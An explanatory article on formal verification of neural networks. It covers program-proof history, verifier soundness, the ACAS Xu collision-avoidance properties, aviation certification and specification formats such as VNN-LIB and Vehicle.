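# Formal verification of deep neural networks

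## What it means to verify a neural network as a program

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Formally verifying a network means using an automated procedure to prove that its output satisfies a stated condition for every input in a stated set, or to find an input for which it does not. The condition and the input set together form the property, or specification. The methods come from program verification, which proves properties of ordinary software. They are in demand mainly because of plans to use networks in aircraft, vehicles and other machines where errors can injure people.

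### Testing and proving

Testing a program means running it on some inputs and checking the results. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1969) considered how to test a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be correct. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Showing their absence requires reasoning from how the mechanism is built rather than treating it as a black box.

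Alan Turing had shown what such reasoning looks like twenty years earlier, in "Checking a large routine", a talk at Cambridge on 24 June 1949. The Turing Archive holds a copy (*AMT/B/8*), and *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces the text. Turing began with the example of a long addition. A checker who sees only the final total has to redo the whole sum at one sitting because of the carries, but one who also sees the total of each column can check the columns separately, in any order. Turing wanted programmers to make programs checkable in the same way, by writing down assertions about the state of the machine at chosen points.

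His example computes n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) on a machine that can only add. If the machine holds r!, it can reach (r + 1)! by adding r + 1 copies of r!. For instance, it gets 4! from 3! = 6 by computing 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24. An inner loop does the adding, using s to count the copies in the running total u, and an outer loop raises r until it equals n. The assertion for the inner loop is u = s · r!. If it holds and the next instruction adds another r!, it still holds with s larger by one. When the inner loop ends, u equals (r + 1) · r!, which is (r + 1)!. When the outer loop ends, r equals n, so the answer is n!. This holds for every n because no step assumes a particular value.

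Turing also had to show that the routine stops. He proposed the quantity 2^80(n − r) + 2^40(r − s) + k, where k numbers the position in the flow diagram. Every step makes this quantity smaller and it cannot go below zero, so the routine must stop. He mentioned, but then set aside, the condition that the result be less than 2^40. *A large routine* (Wiedijk, 2016) argues that Turing was thinking of the Manchester Mark 1, a computer with 40-bit words, on which the routine would go wrong at 15! because of that limit. So a proof about whole numbers carries over to a machine only as far as the machine's arithmetic agrees with it. Networks have the same problem. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that verification may use real numbers where training used rounded ones.

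Robert Floyd made the method fully formal for flowcharts in 1967, and Hoare (1969) adapted it to ordinary program text. Apt and Olderog's *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) gives the modern form of Hoare's notation as {P} S {Q}, which means that if the precondition P is true before the program S runs, the postcondition Q is true when S finishes. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* specifies Turing's routine in the proof tool Why3 with the precondition n ≥ 0 and the postcondition "the result equals n!".

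### The network as a program

A feedforward network is a program that alternates two kinds of operation. An affine step multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, then adds up the products and a constant. An activation function is then applied to the result. This is usually the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An affine sum and its activation form a neuron, and neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer. A layer turns a vector V into ReLU(WV + B), where W holds the weights and B the constants. The last layer often leaves out the ReLU. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) defines a network more generally as a directed acyclic graph, in which each node computes one number from the numbers that arrive along its incoming edges and no path leads back to its starting node.

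A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to work by hand:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y  = h1 + h2
```

The precondition is that x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and the postcondition is y ≤ 2.5. At the input (1, 1), the first neuron gives 2, the second gives 0, and y is 2. At (1, 0), both neurons give 1 and y is 2. At (0.2, 0.9), y is 1.1, and at (−1, 0.5), both neurons and y are 0. The property holds because the largest output anywhere on the square is 2, but running the network on four inputs, or even four million, would not prove it.

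Part of the reason is the number of possible inputs. In the common 32-bit number format, the square contains about 4.5 × 10^18 different input pairs, and a computer that ran the network a billion times a second would need more than 140 years to try them all. A network that reads small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels by 28, has 784 inputs instead of two.

Even a function as tame as this one can misbehave between the sample points, and it is easy to build a network that does. We can pick a point (a, b) well inside the square and add to y the term 3000 · ReLU(0.001 − |x1 − a| − |x2 − b|). Since |z| equals ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), this takes only five more ReLUs. The new network gives exactly the old output except on a diamond that covers one two-millionth of the square, and at the centre of the diamond its output is at least 3. A million random test inputs would all miss the diamond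 about six times in ten. A person who read the weights would notice the extra term at once, which was Dijkstra's point about black boxes.

However, a single run that violates a property refutes it. If the property had been y ≤ 1.5, the run at (1, 1) would have refuted it.

### What is easier than ordinary code, and what is harder

Much of the work in Turing's proof went into the loops. Turing had to find an assertion for each loop that stays true on every pass, and the program as a whole needed a separate argument that it ends. A feedforward network needs neither, because it always performs the same finite list of operations. Recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sentences, do contain loops, but Albarghouthi notes that the length of the input fixes the number of passes, so one can write the loop out as that many copies of its body. A network also has no memory in the programmer's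 sense. It computes each value once, never overwrites it, and never uses two names for one storage cell.

Hoare's composition rule fits networks better than his other rules. If P guarantees some intermediate statement R after the first part of a program, and R guarantees Q after the second part, then P guarantees Q after the whole. A proof about a network can therefore go layer by layer, with an intermediate statement like R between each layer and the next.

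Those statements are hard to write for a neural network. Turing could write u = s · r! because he had designed the routine and knew what u was for. Training sets a hidden neuron's weights, and in general nobody can say what its value stands for. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, a paper on verifying networks for aircraft, judged manual reasoning about large networks impossible for this reason. The verifier has to compute the intermediate statements itself, and if they are too loose, the proof will fail even when the property is true.

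The number of possible cases also makes neural networks hard to verify. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once we know which of these each ReLU does, the whole network becomes a single affine function, which is easy to reason about. But n ReLUs allow up to 2^n combinations. The aircraft networks in the *Reluplex* study had 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. Ordinary programs branch too, but they usually have fewer branches, and a programmer wrote each one for a reason.

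### Why the proofs are about partial properties

Turing proved the functional correctness of his routine for computing the factorial, which has a mathematical definition independent of the routine. Most tasks people give to networks have no such definition. Albarghouthi argues that we cannot define mathematically what it means to recognise cats or translate English into Hindi correctly, and that this is why people use deep learning for these tasks. Cordeiro and colleagues describe networks as programs that emerge from data. The data show what the network should do on the training examples, but nobody has specified what it should do on other inputs.

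People can often specify part of what they want from a network. A classifier, which assigns each input to one of several classes, should not change its answer when a photograph gets slightly brighter. A collision-avoidance network should advise a right turn if an intruding aircraft approaches from the left. A network that describes the objects in a picture should not report that A lies on B, B on C and C on A. Each of these is a precise statement about outputs over a set of inputs, and can be written without defining what a cat is.

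The first example is a local robustness property, the most studied kind. Local robustness means that a classifier gives the same output for every input within a distance ε of a given input. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that a network cannot learn this from data alone, because the property covers all the points near an example and the data contain only the example.

Proving a partial property establishes only that property. A classifier that answered "cat" to every picture would be perfectly robust, and the bound y ≤ 2.5 on the small network would also hold for a network that always outputs zero. Verification of this kind can rule out particular failures, but the case for trusting a network's ordinary performance still rests on testing.

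### The answers a verifier can give

A verifier is a program that takes a network f and a property with precondition P and postcondition Q, and tries to decide whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every input x. It returns one of three answers. "Holds" means the implication is true for all x. "Violated" comes with a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output does not satisfy Q. "Unknown" means the verifier ran out of time or its reasoning was too coarse to decide.

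A verifier is sound if it returns "holds" only when the property does hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "holds" or "violated". Neither is much use alone, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound, and one that always returned "holds" would be complete.

A proof requires soundness, and researchers have mostly given up completeness to gain speed. Albarghouthi classifies the methods by this tradeoff. Constraint-based methods, which the literature calls complete verification, translate the network and the property into a system of equations and inequalities and solve it exactly. Abstraction-based methods pass a whole set of inputs through the network at once, in a simplified form that includes everything the network can do and usually some things it cannot. The property holds if every output in the simplified set satisfies the postcondition. Otherwise,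 the violating output may be one that the network never produces, and the method alone cannot determine whether it is real.

Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it once. An answer of "holds" is harder to check because it comes with no such input, so the user has to trust the verifier or have it produce a proof that a second program can check.

### How two research communities met

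A year before his talk on checking routines, Turing wrote *Intelligent Machinery*, which proposed simple learning machines that Albarghouthi counts as an early form of neural network. Research on program verification and research on neural networks then had almost no contact for decades. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), a survey, takes a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella as the start of the field. They replaced the network with a simplified version in linear constraints, built so that if the simplified version was safe, the real network was too. Whenever the simplified version produced a false counterexample, they refined it. Such early tools could handle only tiny networks.

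Machine-learning researchers came to the problem in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an accurate network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) writes the original input as x and the altered input as x̃, which gives the wrong output although the distance ‖x − x̃‖ is very small.

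*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) recounts that the same altered picture often fooled several networks with different designs, or networks trained on different parts of the data, which was evidence against blaming a quirk of one badly trained network. The paper took these results to suggest that even classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts that determine the right label. Test scores had been the field's main evidence that a network worked, but they did not reveal these failures. The discovery also gave program verification researchers a property that they could write in one line and apply to almost any classifier.

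The turning point came in 2017, when Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 45 prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. At the same conference, Huang and colleagues (2017) addressed image classifiers, using the example of a self-driving car that must recognise a vehicle regardless of camera angle or image flaws.

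The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) grew out of a 2019 workshop and has run every year since 2020. It gave the tools common file formats, ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the property, so that for the first time different groups could run different verifiers on the same problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the July 2026 contest in Lisbon, the organisers ran all the tools themselves on standard rented hardware, using settings that the tools' developers had supplied.

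## Deciding whether a network needs a proof: safety-critical uses

Most neural networks do not need a formal proof. A proof takes an engineer's time to write the property, computing time to run the verifier, and often retraining when the verifier fails. It is worth the effort when a failure would be grave, the network has few inputs or inputs with known limits, engineers can state what the outputs must satisfy, and tests cannot cover the inputs.

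### The four conditions

Aviation grades software by the harm a failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). In the Collins Aerospace talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) suggested that a network at level D, where failures have minor effects, could go through ordinary black-box testing with some extra documentation. At higher levels, developers would also have to justify the claim that the network does nothing unintended. Failures can also be serious without being deadly, as on a satellite, where repairs are difficult and expensive. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used the verifier Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to check the local robustness of networks that detect faults on board a satellite.

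For safety-critical uses, Cofer would start with networks that read a few sensor values, each with a known minimum and maximum, and would leave out images for now. Image networks can be much larger. Among the 2026 competition problems that Ladner and colleagues list, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and about 13,000 adjustable numbers, while the image classifier VGGNet-16 has about 150,000 inputs and 138 million adjustable numbers.

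Networks are best at perception, which Cofer considers the hardest use to verify because the networks are huge and the requirements are hard to write. A network that guides a landing from camera images could kill people if it failed, and nobody can test it on every possible image, but it does not meet the other two conditions. A film recommender is a simpler case because its mistakes are harmless and nobody can define a correct recommendation.

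Ordinary avionics software also relies on testing. To check that the tests are thorough, developers trace each part of the code to a written requirement and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. According to Cofer, neither check works for a network. Its individual weights and neurons don't represent design choices that developers could trace to requirements. Full code coverage is also too easy to reach. A feedforward network performs the same operations on every input, so a handful of tests can exercise all of its code and reveal almost nothing about how it behaves on the inputs in between.

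### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, meets all four conditions. It advises on whether and how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its designers modelled encounters as a series of decisions with partly random outcomes, and precomputed a score for each piece of advice in each situation. In flight, the system looks up the nearest situation in a table and picks the advice with the best score.

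*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the original table needed hundreds of gigabytes, while older certified aircraft computers could hold perhaps 120 MB. Removing entries where the scores varied smoothly shrank the table by a factor of 180, but that still left 120 million situations with five scores each, or over 2 GB. Newer hardware has room for this, but certifying it for aircraft is slow and expensive. Decision trees of up to 100 MB chose the wrong advice in more than 6% of situations. A neural network needed only 2.4 MB.

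The best and second-best scores are often close, so a small error by the network can change the advice. With ordinary squared-error training, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues raised this to 90–94% by penalising errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or another look better. In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures and slightly worse on one operational measure. Julian and colleagues attribute the better results to the network's continuous output, which smooths out the jumps between table entries.

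The developers later replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones to get answers faster, one for each combination of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and five possible previous advisories. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50. Its five inputs are the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. Together, the networks take up less than 3 MB.

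Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient for a continuous network. Even if no encounter went wrong, the test would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about two in a million, and only if the simulated encounters are representative of real ones. Katz and colleagues instead checked ten properties with their verifier, Reluplex. In these networks, the lowest score marks the best advice.

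| Property | Required behaviour | Result in 2017 | Average time per solved network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | Holds on 41 networks; 4 timeouts | 2.7 hours |
| 2 | Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Holds on 1 network; violated on 35 | 8 minutes; 39 minutes |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | Holds on 42 | 11 minutes |
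| 4 | As 3, for a different set of encounters | Holds on 42 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | Holds on 1 | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | Holds on 1 | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timeout on 1 | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | Violated on 1 | 11 hours |
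| 9 | Near intruder after a weak right: strong left | Holds on 1 | 28 hours |
| 10 | Distant intruder, for another network: "clear of conflict" | Holds on 1 | 5.5 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real disagreement between the network and the table, which had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The other violated property was property 2, but there the developers decided that the network's behaviour was acceptable, which meant the property was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn advisory they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

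Some local robustness checks on one of these networks took one second, while property 6 took more than two days. The 2026 competition still pairs the networks with the ten properties, making 186 problems. Ladner and colleagues give a total time limit of six hours for all of them, an average of 116 seconds per problem. The 2017 proof of property 6 took about 1,550 times that average. A tool that runs out of time on a problem scores nothing for it. The new limit reflects faster hardware as well as better algorithms, since entrants can choose a machine with a graphics processor or 64 virtual processor cores.

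### Whether the networks ever flew

There is no sign that any aircraft has used the 45 networks in service. Katz and colleagues called them an early prototype. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes the certified tables as the logic used in operation and the networks as a proposal.

Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the networks with the tables. Where the table advises no turn, the networks agreed with it 92 to 99% of the time. Where it advises a turn, they agreed only 57 to 70% of the time, far below the 90 to 94% that Julian and colleagues reported for their single network. Part of the gap may come from the tables. The five in the newer study cover about 450 million situations, against 120 million in the older one, so the five networks may have learned from a coarser version. Still, a network could satisfy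 all ten properties and disagree with the table in most of the situations that the properties do not cover.

The tables do not satisfy all ten properties either, since properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 each fail on two or three of the five tables. The conflict that Boniol and colleagues see between these failures and the earlier proofs is smaller than it looks. Katz and colleagues found property 2 false on most networks, never settled property 7, and proved property 5 for only one network, which covers a single previous advisory. They also worded properties 1 and 2 in terms of scores, which Boniol and colleagues' method discards. The failures still leave an engineer to decide whether to trust the table or the property when the two disagree.

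The original reason for using a network has also weakened. Boniol and colleagues turned each table into a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions that stores repeated branches only once. This shrank each table from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB without changing any advisories. All five diagrams together take about 12 MB, well within the limit for older aircraft computers, and they allow exact checks of the properties. However, they store only the chosen advisory, not the scores that ACAS Xu needs to combine when several intruders approach at once.

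### A network that estimates the life of a bearing

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace tested formal methods on a neural network in a study published in April 2023, Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA). EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, which maintenance crews use on the ground. A wrong estimate therefore matters less than an error in collision avoidance, but the network is harder to verify.

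Collins also supplied networks for this task to the verification competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, the three networks each have 400 to 800 inputs and process sensor measurements from a series of time steps. Some properties to be verified require the estimate to stay stable when 2 to 16 inputs change by 5 to 40%. Others concern how the estimate responds when readings shift steadily in one direction, and the rest require it to fall in an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges.

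In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, a paper from Collins, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) tried to verify requirements that apply to every possible input. This was too much for the verifier, so they replaced each requirement with many local properties, each covering the inputs around one point in the test data. They first tried to prove each local property with abstract interpretation, and also used simulation to search for counterexamples. They left for future work the question of how well the local properties stand in for the original requirement. Proving a local property is much stronger than testing the same point, but inputs outside the regions around the test points remain unverified.

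EASA concluded from ForMuLA that formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of the agency's certification objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks. It recommended no particular tool. Cofer lists positioning Collins as a technology leader among the project's goals, so the company had a commercial interest in a favourable result, which makes the admission about scale more convincing.

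### What aviation regulators ask for

Neither EASA nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a general rule in force that requires a formal proof for a neural network. EASA is closer to having general rules of some kind. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The specifications are not binding unless EASA adopts them. Unmanned Airspace describes the proposal as covering AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. AVweb reports that the comment period closed in March 2026, that EASA had yet to publish its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

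Formal proof has a clearer place in EASA's concept papers, which are guidance, not law. They set objectives and let the developer choose the method. EASA announced in 2023 that ForMuLA had identified some formal methods as efficient ways to meet those objectives, and Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) also read the guidance as advocating formal methods. So EASA accepts proof in principle but does not require it. That position dates from the papers before the June 2026 version, which extended the guidance to advanced automation and to more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error.

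Under its 2024 roadmap, the FAA first works out what evidence each application needs and leaves broader standards for later. A developer may offer a proof as part of that evidence, but no general FAA rule requires one. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists model validation, data quality, transparency and continued monitoring among the subjects that both regulators are working on, and does not mention formal proof. Proof is already familiar in conventional avionics, where DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main software standard, lets developers use formal methods to meet some of that standard's objectives.

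SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are still developing their joint industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, according to Kirov's *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a keynote for a 2026 conference. A 2023 draft, as Cofer outlined it, required developers to show that a trained network has no unintended behaviour, both on new inputs and when inputs change slightly. For simple networks, Cofer suggested that developers could show this with formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning, or extremely dense training and test data. On that reading, a proof would be acceptable but optional.

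### Power grids

Power grids are an unusually clear example of a use where engineers can state the requirement. Grid operators repeatedly solve an optimisation problem to decide how much power each generator should produce. A network can predict the solution quickly, but the prediction may violate the grid's physical or engineering limits. Ladner and colleagues describe ml4acopf, a set of competition problems about how badly the predictions could violate those limits when demand for power varies around a known pattern.

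The properties come from the optimisation problem. The power entering and leaving each junction must balance, no line may carry more than its limit, and each generator and voltage must stay within its range. A property holds if the worst violation stays below a chosen tolerance. The equations contain sines and cosines, which the competition's file format could not express, so the proposers built them into the network as extra layers. The networks have between 22 and 402 inputs. The proposers acknowledge that their variations in demand do not exactly follow physical laws, so a counterexample may describe a demand pattern that could never occur.

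### The case for doing without a proof

A sceptic can point out that aviation became very safe through testing, redundancy and monitoring, which also work for networks. For ACAS Xu, testing could even be exhaustive. Cofer notes that for some simple systems, rounding the inputs to values in the training data limits or eliminates the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The table lookup already rounds this way, and if the networks did the same, they would receive only the 450 million situations in the tables. Running a network on all of them would take about 12 minutes at the average speed Boniol and colleagues measured on a desktop computer.

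This is a good argument against using a verifier to compare the ACAS Xu networks with their tables. But restricting the inputs to a finite set of values gives up the smoothness that made the network better than the table in simulation, and checking every combination is infeasible with many inputs. A bearing network with 400 inputs would have 2^400 combinations even if each input could take only two values.

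Redundant networks help less than redundant mechanical parts, because a single adversarial example often fools several networks with different designs. A conventional backup avoids this problem. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft and switched from the network's plan to a conventional planner's when necessary. The engineers also tested the system with a deliberately defective network.

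Monitoring works best when checking an answer takes little computation and there is time to replace it. A grid operator can check a predicted solution against the equations and use the slower solver if it fails, so a proof mainly shows in advance how often that might happen. An aircraft has less time. In a separate analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network, Cofer and two co-workers used Marabou to show that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction. They also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, when a monitor has the least time to respond.

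## Writing the property to be proved

A proof about a network f shows only that "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", so if the precondition P or postcondition Q is badly chosen, the proof is valid but proves the wrong property. Some researchers, including Albarghouthi, argue that writing the property is harder than verifying it.

### Why verifiers search for a counterexample

No tool can try every x, but a solver can search for a single x that meets a list of constraints. Verifiers therefore negate the property and look for a counterexample, an x for which P holds and Q fails. The answer is "sat" (satisfiable) if a counterexample exists and "unsat" if none does, which means that the property holds. In the competition rules that Ladner and colleagues set out, each property file defines what counts as a counterexample.

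For the two-input network with the postcondition y ≤ 2.5, the query is whether any x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 give y > 2.5. The answer is "unsat", because y never exceeds 2.

Negating a postcondition also swaps "and" with "or". A robust digit classifier must score the right digit higher than each of the other nine, so a counterexample is an image on which some wrong digit scores at least as high as the right one. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that writers of VNN-LIB 1.0 files have to do this negation by hand. If a writer forgets, the verifier searches for an input that satisfies the postcondition, and the answer "sat" then looks like a violation.

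### Six kinds of property

In the formulas below, class(f(x)) is the class with the best score, and ‖x − c‖ is usually the largest change to any single input. Each formula must hold for every x and, where it appears, every x′.

| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| Local robustness around c | ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε implies class(f(x)) = class(f(c)) |
| Input-output rule | l ≤ x ≤ u implies A·f(x) ≤ b |
| Monotonicity in input i | xᵢ ≥ x′ᵢ, with all other inputs equal, implies f(x) ≥ f(x′) |
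| Equivalence of f and g on a set S | x in S implies ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ δ |
| Global robustness | ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)) |
| Fairness | x and x′ differ only in a protected attribute implies class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)) |

Local robustness rules out adversarial examples within ε of c, but not farther away. Even a small rotation can take an image outside that range, because it can change many pixels by a lot. Local robustness also doesn't show that the network's answer at c is correct. Cordeiro and colleagues use a version that instead limits the change in the output scores to δ. In general, neither version implies the other, because a change within δ can reverse the order of two classes with nearly equal scores, and scores can change by more than δ without changing which class scores highest.

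Engineers write input-output rules from their knowledge of the task. For example, a robot with an obstacle on its right must not move right. A counterexample to such a rule is usually easy to interpret. But they have to think of each rule, and the rule can be wrong, as property 2 of ACAS Xu was.

Albarghouthi's example of monotonicity is that a network predicting house prices should not lower its estimate when the floor area grows. The property restricts the direction of the change but not its size. A network that gives every house the same price satisfies it, and so does one that adds a million for one extra square metre.

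Equivalence matters when engineers replace a network with a smaller or faster one. Albarghouthi argues that requiring agreement on every possible input is too strict, since most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, and suggests requiring it only near a chosen set of images. Even an equivalent network may repeat all the old one's mistakes. If the two networks' scores can differ by up to δ, their decisions may also differ, even when δ is small. To guarantee that two versions of an ACAS Xu network give the same advice, δ must be less than half the gap between the best and second-best scores, and that gap is often tiny.

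No classifier that gives more than one answer over a continuous range of inputs can satisfy global robustness as written in the table, because inputs on either side of the boundary between two answers can be arbitrarily close together. Researchers therefore weaken the property. Confidence-based robustness, which Cordeiro and colleagues describe, allows the answer to change near a boundary, where the network's confidence is low. It adds to the precondition a requirement that the confidence at x be at least some threshold κ, so a network whose confidence never reaches κ satisfies the property trivially.

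The fairness formula requires that changing only a protected attribute, such as an applicant's sex, never changes the decision. A lender's network can satisfy it and still use postcodes that correlate with ethnicity. A formula of this kind also cannot require equal approval rates for two groups, because those rates depend on how common each type of applicant is within each group.

### From an English sentence to a file

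Property 3 of ACAS Xu requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Engineers expressed "directly ahead" and "approaching" as a range for each of the network's five inputs. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the specification platform CAISAR, lists these ranges in physical units and in the scaled units that the networks use.

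| Input | Physical range | Scaled range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| Direction of intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| Intruder's relative heading | 3.10 to 3.14 radians | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| Own speed | 980 to 1,200 feet per second | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 feet per second | 0.3 to 0.5 |

For distance, the scaling subtracts about 19,791 feet and divides by about 60,261. The lowest score marks the best advice, so a counterexample is an input in these ranges for which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the four turns. In VNN-LIB 1.0, with X_0 as the distance and Y_0 as the score for "clear of conflict", part of the file looks like this:

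```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
; ... the other inputs and outputs
(assert (>= X_0 -0.3035311561))   ; 1,500 feet
(assert (<= X_0 -0.2985528119))   ; 1,800 feet
; ... two lines for each of the other inputs
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

A tie counts as a violation here, because the file uses "less than or equal".

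The competition tests this property on all 45 networks. In 2026, it held on 42, the same number as in the 2017 study, and the tools found counterexamples for the other three. Those three networks handle the encounters in which the aircraft will stay vertically separated the longest, so "clear of conflict" may be sensible advice, but neither the English sentence nor the file includes height.

### VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0

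VNN-LIB 1.0 suited local robustness and simple rules like property 3. According to Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) in *The CAISAR Platform*, it can express only a range for each input, a range for each output and a comparison between outputs, all for one network. The competition also accepted files that used "or". Files grow with the network because every input needs its own lines. Cordeiro and colleagues mention an image classifier whose robustness property takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

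Users worked around the limits by changing the network. One set of competition problems, LinearizeNN, concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The network's output must stay close to a linear function of its input, but version 1.0 could not relate outputs to inputs in this way. The proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, plus an extra layer to compute the linear function. To express monotonicity, users could merge two copies of a network into one file.

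Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object to merging because the verifier then checks a different file from the one that runs in the product. Merging also prevents the verifier from reusing results about one copy when it analyses the other. They list three further faults in version 1.0. It had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants. It had no types, so a file could not specify whether the arithmetic was exact or rounded. It also had no formal semantics, which would define mathematically what each file means.

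Version 2.0 supplies all three, and Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda to check that it is consistent. A file can now declare several networks, networks with several inputs and outputs, and values from hidden layers. This query looks for a violation of monotonicity in the first of five inputs:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [1,5])
  (declare-output B float32 [1,1]))
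(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C float32 [1,5])
  (declare-output D float32 [1,1]))
(assert (>= A[0,0] C[0,0]))
(assert (== A[0,1] C[0,1]))   ; and so on for the other three
(assert (< B[0,0] D[0,0]))
```

The line `equal-to f` means that both declarations refer to the same network. `isomorphic-to` is used for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as one before and after retraining. The type `float32` specifies that the answer should be about 32-bit arithmetic. If the writer chooses `real` instead, the verifier is allowed to calculate as if the network used exact real numbers, but the result may be wrong for the network as it runs with rounding.

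The new grammar also allows nonlinear terms that are products of variables. It has no sines or cosines, so the power-grid problems would still need them inside the network. The meaning of a file still depends on ONNX, which has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to define a formal semantics for part of ONNX had not announced a release date by 2026.

In 2026, tools supported old kinds of property more widely than new ones. All 24 problem sets in the competition's main track came in both versions, so tools could fall back on 1.0 for anything they did not support in 2.0. Four sets in the extended track existed only in version 2.0. Six of the 13 tools solved problems from at least one of these sets, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved problems from all four. Two of the four sets, including one of 50 monotonicity problems on ACAS Xu networks, contained only violated properties,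 so they tested how well tools could find counterexamples, not whether they could prove such properties. The organisers plan to move entirely to version 2.0 in 2027.

### Vehicle and CAISAR

Vehicle and CAISAR are higher-level languages in which an engineer writes the property much as a mathematician would. A compiler then produces the queries, so the engineer doesn't have to write thousands of lines of constraints in scaled units.

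*Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026) gives an example in Vehicle. A network steers a car in a crosswind using its current and previous position readings, x and y. To keep the car on the road, the network must satisfy |f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever x and y both lie between −3.25 and 3.25. The network takes scaled inputs x0 and x1, where x = 8·x0 − 4 and y = 8·x1 − 4. An absolute value can break its limit in two directions, so Vehicle produces two queries. One tests whether 16·x0 − 8·x1 + f can be 2.75 or less, with x0 and x1 between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the other covers the opposite direction. If both results are "unsat", the property holds. Someone writing these queries by hand could easily get a sign or a constant wrong.

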